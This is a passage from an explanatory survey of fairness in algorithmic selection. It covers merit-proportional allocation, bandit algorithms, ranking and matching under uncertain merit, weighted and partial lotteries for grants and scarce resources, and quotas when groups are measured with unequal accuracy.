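|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best worker | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 900 |
| Merit = e^(10 × success rate) | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% | 878 |
| Merit = success rate squared | 54% | 24% | 17% | 6% | 726 |
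| Calibrated fairness | 44% | 25% | 20% | 11% | 679 |
| Merit = success rate | 39% | 26% | 22% | 13% | 657 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 575 |

When the platform squares the success rate, it gains about 70 successes and B2 loses more than half of their work. The platform has to decide how much a difference in performance should matter. This is a value judgement, so nobody can tell from data about the workers which row is fair. Wang and colleagues describe the function as a design choice that depends on the application.

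Even using the plain success rate to measure merit involves a judgment about what matters. Two workers who succeed 98 and 94 percent of the time would get 51 and 49 percent of the tasks, although the second fails three times as often. If the platform cares about avoiding failures, it might make merit inversely proportional to the failure rate, which would give them 75 and 25 percent.

Wang and colleagues used exponential functions in their experiments, including the one in the table. With these functions, relative shares depend on the differences between success rates instead of their ratios. In the four-worker example, the function in the table almost restores winner-takes-all. For two news articles with click rates of 2 and 6 percent, the same function gives the second only 1.5 times as much exposure, although readers click on it three times as often. Steep functions also weaken the guarantee.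 For success rates between 0 and 1, this function has an L/γ of about 220,000, so with four workers the bound on fairness regret is uninformative until the platform has assigned nearly 50 billion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Each candidate's share also depends on how many candidates there are. If merit were the success rate and 96 more workers as weak as B2 joined the platform, A1's share would fall from 39 to 3 percent, and the platform would expect only 326 successes in 1,000 tasks. Calibrated fairness has nearly the same effect on A1. A platform that uses either rule therefore needs a defensible standard for who may join, and neither rule provides one.

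In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked 200 Americans to rate the fairness of three ways a loan officer could divide $50,000 between two applicants: giving everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, dividing the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates. Each participant saw one of four pairs of rates. Participants rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal one for all four pairs, even when the rates were 55 and 50 percent. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant when the rates were 55 and 50 or 70 and 40 percent. For the two pairs with the widest gaps, the ratings of these two options did not differ significantly.

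In a second experiment, 1,800 participants also learned whether each applicant was black or white. The proportional split again did best overall. When the applicants' rates were 70 and 40 percent, participants rated an equal split as fairer than giving everything to the better applicant, but only if the better applicant was white. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for affirmative action.

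Saxena and colleagues call the proportional split calibrated fairness, although it is closer to fairness of exposure. The difference is small here. For repayment rates of 70 and 40 percent, the first applicant gets 64 percent of the money under the proportional split and 65 percent under calibrated fairness. A more serious limitation is that the proportional split was the only compromise offered, so the experiments cannot show whether people would prefer it to a steeper one, such as the 75/25 split from squaring the repayment rates. Participants also didn't have to accept a lottery, because money can be divided.

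### Several places at once

Exactly proportional shares can be impossible when a decision maker selects several candidates at once. Suppose the platform picks two different workers each time and merit is the success rate squared. A1 should then fill 54 percent of the places, which would require a 107 percent chance of being picked each time. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) concludes that proportional shares cannot be guaranteed in such settings.

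Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026) handle this in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* by capping each candidate's chance at 100 percent and dividing what is left among the others in proportion to merit. A1 would always get a place, and A2, B1 and B2 would have chances of 51, 36 and 13 percent of getting the other place.

### When merit depends on teammates

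When the selected people work together, one person's contribution can depend on who else is on the team. *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection* (Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four candidates for an engineering team. The team of Alice and Bob is worth 2. The team of Alice and Carlos is worth 1, as is the team of Carlos and David. Every other team, of any size, is worth nothing.

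A standard measure from game theory, the Shapley value, averages what each person adds over all the orders in which the team could form. It gives Alice 1/6, Bob and Carlos 0, and David −1/6. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that this gives weight to teams that no sensible employer would choose. They propose the expected marginal contribution (EMC), which uses the employer's actual chances of choosing each team S:

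EMC of i = sum over all teams S of (chance of S) × (value of S with i added − value of S)

Someone who is already in S adds nothing to it. Suppose the employer never takes David without Alice, and picks each of the 12 remaining teams (including the empty one) with equal probability. The contributions of Alice, Bob, Carlos and David are then 3/12, 1/12, −1/12 and −2/12. Bob now ranks above Carlos, although neither candidate has changed, because merit on this view depends partly on the employer's policy.

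Kleine Buening and colleagues call a policy meritocratic if it meets two conditions:

1. Always including any one person would not increase the expected value.
2. If one person has a better chance than another, then including the first and excluding the second is worth at least as much as the reverse.

Always choosing the most valuable team satisfies both conditions, so this definition does not prevent winner-takes-all outcomes. It also counts always choosing Carlos and David as meritocratic, because adding or exchanging one person would not improve their team, even though Alice and Bob together would be worth twice as much.

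The definition also conflicts with simple rules and group parity. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated admissions to a Norwegian master's programme, using real application and exam records to generate 200 applicants. The faculty wanted good results in all three of its compulsory courses, so an applicant's contribution depended on who else got in. When the algorithm could set each applicant's chance of admission separately, it achieved high utility with almost no violations of the two conditions. Using a single scoring formula for everyone produced much lower utility and many serious violations of the second condition. Requiring men's and women's selection rates to be within 10 percentage points of each other also reduced utility and led to more serious violations.

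This shows a conflict with the faculty's definition of merit. A faculty that valued a balanced class for its own sake would define merit differently. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis use expected marginal contribution in their model of yearly admissions, where the university must set its policy before seeing the applicants.

### Proportional shares in teams

Sharma and colleagues combine team-based merit with proportional shares. Their measure of merit, the K-Shapley value, is the average amount that a person adds on joining a random group of 0 to K − 1 others, where K is the number of places and each group size counts equally. They prove that only this measure satisfies four conditions, including that people who contribute equally get equal values and people who never contribute get zero.

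With two places, the K-Shapley values in the engineering example are 1/2 for Alice, 1/3 each for Bob and Carlos, and 1/6 for David. Alice should therefore have a 75 percent chance of selection, Bob and Carlos 50 percent each, and David 25 percent. David no longer has a negative value, because he would spoil teams of three, which are not possible here.

Lotteries that give everyone these same chances can produce teams of different value. The employer could choose Alice and Bob half the time, Alice and Carlos a quarter of the time, and Carlos and David a quarter of the time, for an average value of 1.5. Or it could choose Alice with each of the others a quarter of the time, and Bob and Carlos the remaining quarter. Everyone has the same chances as before, but the average value is only 0.75. Sharma and colleagues' algorithm uses the most random lottery that gives everyone the right chances,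 without accounting for which people work well together.

Learning is also harder when the decision maker sees only the team's overall result. Sharma and colleagues prove that fairness regret must then grow at least as fast as T^(2/3) in the worst case, compared with √T when each person's result is visible. Their proof uses two nearly identical situations that differ only in the value of one team, by an amount Δ:

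1. Detecting the difference takes about 1/Δ² trials of that team, and trying it so often is unfair to everyone else.
2. Failing to detect it means using the wrong shares, which costs about Δ per round, or ΔT in total.
3. The two costs balance when Δ is about T^(−1/3), and both are then about T^(2/3).

Their main algorithm, IW-KSVFair, matches this rate apart from logarithmic factors. It usually draws a team using its current estimates of merit, but occasionally chooses one completely at random. It then builds the team one person at a time, in random order, and credits each person with the improvement that follows when they are added. Because it draws some teams more often than others, it reweights these credits to avoid bias.

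Sharma and colleagues tested IW-KSVFair in runs of up to 100 million trials, choosing five of 20 simulated candidates in one test and ten of 534 Facebook users to spread a message in another. Fairness regret grew at about the predicted rate for both IW-KSVFair and a simpler algorithm that explores first and then fixes its shares, but the simpler algorithm had much more regret overall. The regret of the other methods, including equal random selection and a method with fixed minimum shares, grew almost in proportion to the number of trials. For the 20 candidates, the exact version of IW-KSVFair took about 21 hours to run 100 million trials, while an approximation took about 80 seconds and was almost as fair.

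The method would be wasteful to use with real people. Because teams are built one person at a time, the average trial fills only three of the five places, or 5.5 of the ten. The fairness measure is designed to ignore team size and consider only how the filled places are divided, so it does not count the opportunities lost in the empty places as unfair. A crowdsourcing platform would also have to run the same kind of job with one worker, then two, and so on, to find out what each person adds.

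## Ranking and lotteries when merit is known only as a probability

Proportional shares require a lottery even when the decision maker knows everyone's merit exactly, whereas Singh and colleagues randomise only because merit is uncertain. If the crowdsourcing platform knew the four success rates, their rule would put A1 first every time. Other candidates get a chance at the best places only to the extent that they might deserve them.

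### From two candidates to a full ranking

The rule starts from an axiom about two candidates, A and B. If the probability that A's merit equals or exceeds B's is at least ρ, then the probability that A is treated no worse than B must also be at least ρ. In the earlier example, the applicant with a 3.8 grade average had a 45 percent chance of being better than the one with a 3.9. The axiom therefore gives the applicant with the 3.8 a 45 percent chance of getting the job and the other a 55 percent chance.

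For longer rankings, Singh and colleagues compare where candidates are placed with where they probably belong. A lottery over rankings is φ-fair if, for every candidate x and every number of places k,

chance that x is placed in the top k ≥ φ × probability that x is among the k best

The probability on the right comes from the posterior distribution. Suppose a candidate has a 30 percent probability of being among the ten best. Full fairness, φ = 1, requires the decision maker to rank the candidate in the top ten at least 30 percent of the time. With φ = 0.9, 27 percent is enough, and with φ = 0 there is no minimum.

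Only the order of merits matters, so nobody has to choose a similarity measure or a merit function. The drawback is that a candidate who is certainly better, even if only slightly, always gets the better place.

The decision maker would usually prefer to sort candidates by expected merit. Singh and colleagues assume that each place has a weight, which never increases further down the list, and that utility is the sum of weight times merit. Sorting then maximises expected utility, because swapping two candidates who are out of order never reduces it. But sorting gives the applicant with the 3.8 average no chance. Any fixed ranking has the same problem if someone has a small probability of deserving a higher place than the one it gives them.

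Thompson sampling is fully fair if the decision maker ranks all the candidates by their random draws from the posterior distribution, instead of only picking the highest. Each candidate's chance of a top-k place then equals the probability that they deserve one, which is the minimum that full fairness requires. Every fully fair policy gives these same chances, because the chances of a top-k place and the probabilities of deserving one both add up to k over all candidates. Nobody can therefore get more than their minimum without someone else getting less than theirs.

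### Finding the best φ-fair lottery

A decision maker who accepts a φ below 1 could use Thompson sampling with probability φ and the sorted ranking otherwise. This mixture is φ-fair but often gives up more utility than necessary. Singh and colleagues find the best φ-fair lottery with a linear program, in which p(x, k) is the chance that candidate x gets place k:

maximise the sum of p(x, k) × weight of place k × expected merit of x

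subject to the φ-fairness condition for every x and k, with each candidate's chances adding up to 1, each place's chances adding up to 1, and no negative chances

The solution is a table of chances, which the decision maker must turn into a lottery over complete rankings. A theorem that Birkhoff proved in 1946 guarantees that this is possible:

1. Find a ranking in which every candidate takes a place where their remaining chance is above zero.
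2. Give that ranking a weight equal to the smallest of those chances, and subtract the weight from each of them.
3. Repeat until no chances remain, then draw one of the rankings according to the weights.

Singh and colleagues give an example with three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. The first two places are equally valuable and the third is worthless. X certainly has merit 1, while Y and Z each have merit 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently of each other. If ties are broken at random, X belongs in the top two 92 percent of the time, because a three-way tie occurs a quarter of the time and puts X last in a third of those cases. Y and Z are equally likely to belong there.

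| Policy | X first | X in top two | Y first | Y in top two | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, φ = 1 | 58% | 92% | 21% | 54% | 1.458 |
| X always in top two, order random | 50% | 100% | 25% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Linear program, φ = 12/13 | 54% | 100% | 23% | 50% | 1.5 |

The second policy maximises utility and is φ-fair up to φ = 6/7, because X comes first 50 percent of the time instead of 58 percent. Putting X first slightly more often raises φ to 12/13 without reducing utility. The lottery in the last row uses the orders XYZ and XZY 27 percent of the time each, and YXZ and ZXY 23 percent each. The simple mixture would give about 0.04 less utility at the same φ. Above 12/13, the decision maker must sometimes leave X out of the top two, and utility falls steadily to 1.458.

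The loss can be much larger than the roughly 3 percent here. In the job portal example, where the best minority candidate was hidden among 50, full fairness reduced expected utility from 1 to about 0.02.

The program requires each candidate's probability of being among the k best, which the decision maker can estimate by repeatedly drawing merits from the posterior. With 40 candidates, about 44,000 draws give at least a 97.5 percent chance that every estimate is within one percentage point of the true value. The program is practical for several hundred candidates.

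### Films and conference papers

Singh and colleagues used MovieLens, a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings, to test how much fairness reduces ranking quality. They defined a film's merit as its average rating and estimated it from a tenth of the ratings, which left considerable uncertainty. They ranked sets of 40 films from the same genre. Their measure of ranking quality gives less weight to lower places, with the tenth counting 29 percent as much as the first.

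Full fairness lowered this measure by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2 percent in the most extreme settings tested. For values of φ between 0 and 1, the linear program did better than the simple mixture, especially when φ was high.

These losses are larger than they sound, because when most films have similar ratings, even a poor ranking scores close to the best one. If the films' average ratings had a mean of 3.3 stars and a standard deviation of 0.5, a random order would score only 5 to 6 percent below the best one. Singh and colleagues also note that the industry would consider a 2 percent drop substantial.

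In their second experiment, they ran a system that recommended papers to participants at KDD 2020, a data-mining conference held online. They randomly assigned users to a ranking sorted by estimated relevance or to one produced by Thompson sampling.

| | Sorted ranking | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 213 | 248 |
| Inequality of exposure (Gini coefficient) | 0.330 | 0.300 |
| Pages of recommendations viewed per user | 10.8 | 10.8 |
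| Abstracts read per user | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Papers added to calendar per user | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| PDFs read per user | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks added per user | 0.32 | 0.61 |

A Gini coefficient of 0 would mean every paper got equal exposure. Under Thompson sampling, roughly half as many papers fell into the lowest tier of exposure. None of the differences in engagement was statistically significant.

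With so few users, only a large difference could have been statistically significant. About 43 percent of users with the sorted ranking read at least one abstract, compared with 41 percent of the others. A standard 95 percent interval for the effect runs from a fall of 11 or 12 percentage points to a rise of about 7. A very large drop in engagement is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not rule out a loss big enough to matter to a commercial platform.

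Part of the uncertainty also came from assumptions by Singh and colleagues. They assumed that each paper's relevance followed a bell curve, and chose its width so that every paper had a reasonable chance of being highly relevant to someone. The trial shows that randomising spreads attention more evenly, but nobody checked the assumed probabilities against actual relevance, so it cannot show that the papers got the attention they deserved.

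### The moonshot and the choice of merit

The rule ignores how much candidates differ in merit, so it can block a gamble well worth taking. Suppose a funding agency must choose between two researchers. The first will certainly produce work with a merit of 1. The second has a 1 percent chance of producing work with a merit of 1,000, and otherwise produces nothing. The second researcher's expected merit is 10, but a fully fair agency can fund that researcher only 1 percent of the time.

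Singh and colleagues reply that the problem is the agency's definition of merit. If the agency defines merit as the number of citations but wants breakthroughs, it should change the definition, for example to the probability of more than 100,000 citations. It could then choose the researcher with the better chance of a breakthrough.

This solves the agency's problem but creates a loophole. The agency calculates the new merit from its own evidence, so it knows each researcher's merit exactly, and the second researcher's chance rises from 1 percent to 100. A bank could likewise define merit as the probability of repayment according to its records, and sorting applicants by credit score could then count as fully fair. The rule protects candidates only if merit is a fact about them, such as a worker's true success rate, rather than the decision maker's estimate of that fact.

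The posterior distribution can also contain contested judgements. Singh and colleagues discuss an admissions officer who believes that rich applicants' test scores overstate their ability because they can afford tutors. They prefer that the officer state a probability distribution for merit, given an applicant's score and wealth, and derive applicants' chances of admission from it, rather than subtract points from the scores.

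Suppose a rich applicant scores 1500 and a poor one 1450, and the uncertainty about each one's ability has a standard deviation of 60 points. Without any adjustment to the scores, the probability that the rich applicant is better is 72 percent. If tutoring added 40 points to the rich applicant's score, this probability falls to 55 percent. In a lottery for a single place weighted by these probabilities, the correction raises the poor applicant's chance from 28 to 45 percent. In a ranking by adjusted score, a 40-point correction would change nothing, while a 60-point correction would reverse the result.

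Fleisher's objection to similarity measures applies here too, since the rule enforces a judgement that someone has already made. Singh and colleagues accept this, but argue that experts can state and audit assumptions about merit more easily than choices hidden in an algorithm. That seems right for the factual assumptions, though what counts as merit remains a moral question. Later grades can show whether 40 points was too much, at least for admitted students, but no later result could show that two people were 0.1 apart on a similarity measure.

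### Unstable predictions and overlapping groups

Predictions also change for reasons unrelated to the candidates, such as random choices in model training. Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, require that a small change in the predictions cause only a small change in the ranking. They also require anonymity, which means that swapping two people's predictions also swaps their treatment.

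A fixed ranking is provably unstable unless it ignores the predictions. As the predictions gradually shift from favouring one candidate to favouring another, the ranking has to switch their order at some point. It also cannot be anonymous, because it must put one of two people with identical predictions first. Thompson sampling is both stable and anonymous.

Suppose a model gives two applicants probabilities of 0.61 and 0.60 of being suitable, and retraining reverses these numbers. If the employer ranks them by probability, the first applicant's chance of coming top drops from 100 percent to 0. If the employer instead uses each applicant's probability to draw at random whether they count as suitable, ranks suitable applicants above unsuitable ones, and breaks ties by coin flip, the chance drops only from 50.5 to 49.5 percent.

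Thompson sampling also preserves a form of group fairness. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities are calibrated within each of many groups, which may overlap, such as women, older applicants and older women. Devic and colleagues prove that a ranking lottery based on such a model has a corresponding guarantee for the same groups at every place in the ranking. A ranking sorted to maximise utility can lose this guarantee. The guarantee concerns accuracy and does not equalise selection rates, so a group with fewer suitable members may still get fewer of the top places.

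### When people want different places

A ranking assumes that everyone wants first place most, but applicants for jobs or schools often have different preferences. Suppose two equally qualified doctors apply for two posts, and one prefers the hospital while the other prefers the clinic. Assigning the posts by coin flip treats the doctors identically, so it satisfies the rule of similar treatment, but half the time each gets the post the other wanted.

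Devic, Kempe and colleagues (2023) conclude from a case like this, in *Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty*, that qualifications should entitle people to outcomes they want. They first define fairness for known merits. An assignment is fair if, whenever a post goes to someone less qualified for it than another applicant, that applicant has a post they like better. Economists call such an assignment stable.

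For uncertain merits, Devic and colleagues imagine drawing everyone's merits from the posterior, revealing them and making a fair assignment. For every k, each applicant's chance of getting one of their k favourite posts in the real lottery must be at least φ times their chance in this imaginary process. If everyone likes the posts in the same order, this is the ranking rule of Singh and colleagues. Devic and colleagues also found an error in the earlier proof that inaccurate estimates of these chances do little harm, and proved a version that covers both ranking and matching.

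The employer can achieve full fairness by drawing merits at random from their probability distribution and assigning places accordingly, but this can waste opportunities. Suppose four equally qualified applicants compete for four places. Two of them like place 1 best and place 2 second, and the other two like place 2 best and place 1 second. Nobody wants places 3 and 4. If the applicants choose in random order, each gets their favourite with probability 5/12 and their second choice with probability 1/12. A better lottery gives each applicant their favourite with probability 1/2 and never their second choice. This lottery is also fully fair, so in matching, unlike in ranking, a fully fair lottery can sometimes be improved without making it less fair.

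Shen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in the Assignment Problem with Uncertain Priorities*, show that efficiency of this kind can conflict with fairness. They consider places for which all applicants have a single order of priority, known only as a probability, and compare two standards:

- If one applicant's priority is better than another's in the sense of having at least as good a chance of being in the top k for every k, the first should prefer their own chances of places to the other's.
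- If one applicant has priority over another with probability 0.7, the first should prefer their own place to the other's at least 70 percent of the time.

Both standards sound reasonable, but no method can guarantee both. The second also conflicts with efficiency. Drawing a priority order and letting applicants choose in turn satisfies the second standard. Shen and colleagues' two new algorithms are efficient and satisfy the first.

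Each standard also allows unfair results. The first permits a coin flip between two applicants even if one certainly has priority. The second depends only on how often one applicant does better than the other, not on how much better. Suppose applicants A and B have equal priority and rank 100 places the same way. Half the time A gets the best place and B gets the worst, and half the time A gets the worst and B gets the 99th. Each does better half the time, but A has a much better deal.

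Equal chances can be wasteful even when suitability is certain. In *Fair-by-design matching*, García-Soriano and Bonchi (2018) describe four people and three jobs. Three people can do only the same two jobs, and the fourth can do the remaining one. A lottery that gives everyone a two-thirds chance would leave the fourth person's job empty a third of the time without helping the other three. Their method instead raises each person's chance until raising it further would lower the chance of someone whose chance is no higher. The fourth person then always gets a job, and the others keep their two-thirds chance.

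Devic and colleagues' matching rule guarantees fairness only to applicants. *Improving Fairness in Matching under Uncertainty* criticises this and proposes a rule that is also fair to the other side, such as universities or employers.

### Should high-stakes places go by lottery?

Some public schools and medical schools have used lotteries for admissions, and hospitals have used them to allocate scarce COVID-19 treatments. Many people are still uneasy about missing out on a job through a lottery. Singh and colleagues suggest two practical reasons. The decision maker has more to lose when the stakes are high, and an applicant who faces a single draw can't check that it happened, whereas an auditor can test thousands of product rankings statistically.

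A single lottery is also fair only ex ante, because the loser ends up with nothing. Singh and colleagues answer that a fixed rule has the same problem. Choosing an applicant with a grade average of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is also close to random, though easier to defend.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson draw on the philosopher John Broome to make a stronger case for lotteries. A person has a claim to something if fairness gives them a reason to receive it, such as need, desert or merit. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51 and 49 percent. A hospital that always treats the patient with the higher chance of survival completely overrides the other's claim. Broome proposes a lottery weighted by the strength of claims, so that those who lose have at least had a chance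 of receiving the resource.

This argument goes further than that of Singh and colleagues. If merit were the survival chance and the hospital knew it exactly, their rule would always give the kidney to the first patient, but Broome would still hold a lottery.

Brad Hooker objected that weighted lotteries can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain, Creel and Wilson discuss a version of this objection in which one patient has a 99 percent chance of survival and another has a 1 percent chance, so the second would win once in a hundred draws. They respond with a partial lottery, in which the strongest claims succeed automatically, the weakest fail, and only those near the cut-off enter the draw. This avoids the worst results but gives up part of the original argument for lotteries, since people with weak claims again have no chance.

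Critics also object that nobody can measure the strength of claims. Jain, Creel and Wilson answer that every method of allocation has to measure something, and that uncertainty about the measurement is a reason to avoid leaving the same people with nothing every time. They do not support lotteries for decisions that do not depend on comparing people's claims, such as whether a criminal defendant is guilty. They also do not regard the inconsistency of human judges as a substitute for a lottery, because human errors tend to fall on the same disadvantaged groups.

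One study measured what is lost by using a lottery instead of ranking people by predicted risk. It used records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland who had received no assistance. A hypothetical support programme had places for a quarter of them, intended for those who would stay unemployed for at least a year. About 44 percent of the whole group stayed unemployed that long, compared with 63 percent of the quarter with the highest predicted risk.

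In the partial lottery, half the places went to the people with the highest predictions, and the rest were drawn by lot from the next 25 percent. This reduced the share of correct choices by only 0.8 percent. A more selective method used 11 models trained on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 models put in the top quarter got a place, and the others entered a lottery weighted by how many models had put them there. For one type of model, this randomised 32 percent of the places, and the share of correct choices fell only from 64.3 to 64.1 percent.

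The lottery made the allocation only slightly worse because the predictions were a poor guide to who deserved a place near the cut-off. A lottery would do more harm where predictions are better. The test measured how well places were targeted at people at risk, not how many of them the programme would have helped to find work.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that if a funder has a complete probability model, some fixed choice gives at least as much expected utility as any lottery. This is because a lottery's expected utility is the average over the selections it might make, and at least one of those must be as good as the average. Jain, Creel and Wilson suggest that the utility lost by randomising may be illusory because the predictions are uncertain. That can be right if the funder's probabilities are biased or unreliable,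 but not if they already reflect the uncertainty. The proof does not affect the fairness argument for lotteries, because it counts only the funder's gains.

Research funders have provided the main practical test of these ideas. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using partial lotteries in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation, the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation are among those that followed. Supporters hope lotteries will save reviewers from arguing over near-ties, encourage risky proposals and reduce the advantage of already successful researchers. Goldberg and colleagues cite surveys in which most scientists with doctorates supported the idea. Lotteries have also spread to conferences. In 2025, the USENIX Security Conference used one to decide which accepted papers would get long talks.

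Many funders draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold, so a proposal that every reviewer scored 9 or 10 can lose to one that every reviewer scored 6 or 7. Goldberg and colleagues consider this unacceptable. They require that when two proposals' ranges of plausible quality do not overlap, the worse one never wins while the better one loses. The Swiss foundation avoids the problem by estimating a range for each proposal and drawing lots only among those whose range includes the provisional cut-off. It draws the winners publicly from a glass jar, which shows that the draw is genuine, but applicants would need to see the estimates to judge whether the right proposals were entered.

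Goldberg and colleagues propose MERIT, a method for funders who can estimate a range for each proposal's quality but not the probabilities within it. It maximises the expected number of truly best proposals selected in the worst case the ranges allow. If two proposals with overlapping ranges compete for one grant, either could be better, so a fixed choice might never pick the better one, whereas a coin flip picks it half the time. In simulations based on Swiss grant reviews and two AI conferences, MERIT matched existing methods on average and did better in the worst case, the criterion it was designed to optimise.

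MERIT doesn't account for how much the ranges overlap. Proposals with ranges of 5 to 9 and 8.9 to 10 would have equal chances, even though the second is probably better. If the posterior also made the second very likely to be better, the rule of Singh and colleagues would select it nearly every time. MERIT therefore makes sense only for a funder that can't put probabilities on quality.

Working without probabilities can also mean that a larger budget lowers an applicant's chance of funding. Suppose reviewers disagree so much about proposal W that its range overlaps with all the others. Proposal B is clearly better than C, D and E, whose ranges overlap. With one grant, W and B each have a 50 percent chance, because either could be the best. With two grants, B certainly deserves one, and W, C, D and E could each deserve the other, so W's chance falls to 25 percent. Goldberg and colleagues prove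 that no method can always both achieve the best worst case and avoid such drops. Full fairness, as Singh and colleagues define it, avoids them because a candidate is always at least as likely to be among the two best as to be the best.

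## When one group is measured less accurately than another

Decision makers are often less certain about candidates from one group than about those from another. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of college recruiters, who may judge applicants from schools in their own country more accurately than those from abroad. The paper calls this difference in accuracy implicit variance, because decision makers are often unaware of it. It can produce unequal selection even if the groups are equally good and nobody is prejudiced.

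Suppose true merit follows the same bell curve in two equally large groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each candidate's test score is their true merit plus a random error that averages zero. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the well-measured group and 1.5 in the noisy group.

If an employer accepts every score above 1.5, 9 percent of the well-measured group and 20 percent of the noisy group pass. The larger errors spread the noisy group's scores more widely, so more of its members have very high or very low scores.

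An employer who knows about the errors can correct for them with a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards the average:

estimate = mean merit + (score − mean merit) × variance of merit / (variance of merit + variance of error)

A score of 2.5 becomes an estimate of 2.0 in the well-measured group but 0.77 in the noisy group. If the employer accepts every estimate above 1, 13 percent of the well-measured group and 4 percent of the noisy group pass. Which group is disadvantaged therefore depends on how the employer treats the noise.

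Those two cut-offs fill different numbers of places. The table compares the rules when the employer has places for about 15 percent of all candidates.

| Rule | Selection rate (well-measured / noisy) | Average true merit of those selected | Chance of selection for a candidate with true merit 2 (well-measured / noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw scores | 9% / 20% | 1.03 | 84% / 63% |
| Equal selection rates | 15% / 15% | 1.14 | 95% / 53% |
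| Highest Bayesian estimates | 20% / 9% | 1.17 | 98% / 39% |

Under all three rules, an outstanding candidate is less likely to be selected if they belong to the noisy group, even when raw scores favour that group as a whole. The group's extra places go to less able members whose scores were raised by measurement error. Under the raw-score rule, a candidate of average merit has a 16 percent chance of selection in the noisy group, compared with about 0.1 percent in the well-measured one.

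### When a quota raises quality

In the table, requiring equal selection rates improves on raw scores. Emelianov and colleagues prove more generally that equal rates produce higher average merit than raw scores if merit follows the same bell curve in both groups, the errors average zero, there are many candidates and the employer does not select exactly half of them. A looser quota, such as the four-fifths rule, does at least as well as raw scores but not as well as equal rates.

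The proof for an employer that selects fewer than half has three steps:

1. Ranking by raw scores takes too many people from the noisy group. The best possible selection uses Bayesian estimates and takes fewer people from the noisy group than from the well-measured one, relative to their sizes.
2. As the noisy group's selection rate moves away from this best value in either direction, average merit keeps falling.
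3. Equal selection rates lie between the raw-score result and the best value, so moving from raw scores to equal rates always raises average merit.

If the employer selects more than half of the applicants, raw scores put the less accurately measured group at a disadvantage instead, because measurement error pushes its unlucky members below the cut-off. Here too, choosing the same share of each group improves the selection.

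When places are few, this quota helps by reducing the number of people selected from the group measured less accurately. This result assumes that the employer selects on raw scores, so it does not apply if the employer already discounts uncertain ones. An employer with little data about a minority group may already do this.

Emelianov and colleagues tested the theory on 384,977 results from a 2009 Indian entrance exam. They treated the actual grades as true merit and added artificial errors, which were up to ten times as large for women as for men. When places were few, selecting men and women at equal rates raised the average merit of those selected by up to about 30 percent. When the errors were about equally large for both sexes, equal rates lowered average merit by around 2 percent, because more men had very high grades. Because the errors were artificial, the test shows how the rules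 behave on realistic grades but not how noisy real admissions are.

Many employers draw up a shortlist from noisy information and then learn more at interview. Even if interviews reveal true merit perfectly, a quota for the shortlist improves the quality of the final selection when the shortlist is only slightly longer than the number of places, or when it includes more than half of the candidates. In simulations with places for 10 percent of candidates, the quota raised quality by up to 40 percent. When the shortlist was of intermediate length, the quota lowered quality by at most 2 percent. However, shortlisting the groups at equal rates sometimes made the final selection more unequal than it would have been without a quota.

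Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2021) add employers who use Bayesian estimates in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance*. A quota cannot improve the expected quality of their selections, but the loss is limited. If the employer selects no more than half of the candidates and average merit is not negative, then

quality without a quota / quality with equal rates ≤ 1 + p(ν − 1) / (p + (1 − p)ν)

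where p is the noisy group's share of the candidates and ν is the standard deviation of its scores divided by that of the other group's scores. In the example, p is 0.5 and ν is 1.61, so the Bayesian selection can be at most 23 percent better. It is actually 3 percent better.

Before imposing a quota, a policymaker therefore needs to know how an employer uses scores. Emelianov and colleagues think this should be fairly easy to find out, because the Bayesian method, unlike the raw-score method, uses group membership.

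The quota's advantage over raw scores also depends on the groups having equal true merit. If the noisy group in the example were better by 0.5 on average, the theory would guarantee an improvement only for an employer that selects fewer than 7 percent or more than 77 percent of candidates. At some selection rates between those limits, the quota would lower quality. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) notes another limitation, that such models ignore how candidates respond to the selection procedure.

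### Systematic underrating and reserved places

Random errors make some candidates look better than they are and others worse, whereas systematic underrating makes everyone in a group look worse. In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when reserving a place on a shortlist for a member of the underrated group would correct for this enough to improve the shortlist's quality. Their example is the Rooney Rule, adopted by the American National Football League in 2002, which requires teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach.

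In their model, a committee chooses finalists from a large pool with α minority candidates for every majority candidate. Merit has the same distribution in both groups, and the chance that someone's merit is at least t is

1 / t^(1 + δ)

This is a power law, which fits quantities such as citations, where a few people achieve far more than the rest. A smaller δ makes the best people stand out more. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides the merit of every minority candidate by β.

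The reserved place changes the outcome only if the committee would otherwise choose no minority candidates. The committee then replaces the weakest finalist with the best minority candidate. This raises expected quality if the minority candidate has higher expected merit than the replaced finalist, even given that the committee preferred the finalist.

The condition is simplest for two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority one. Let z be the expected merit of the best majority candidate. The second-best majority candidate then has expected merit z × δ/(1 + δ), and the best minority candidate has about z × α^(1/(1 + δ)). The reserved place therefore raises quality if

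α^(1/(1 + δ)) > δ/(1 + δ)

If δ is 1, this means more than one minority candidate for every four majority candidates.
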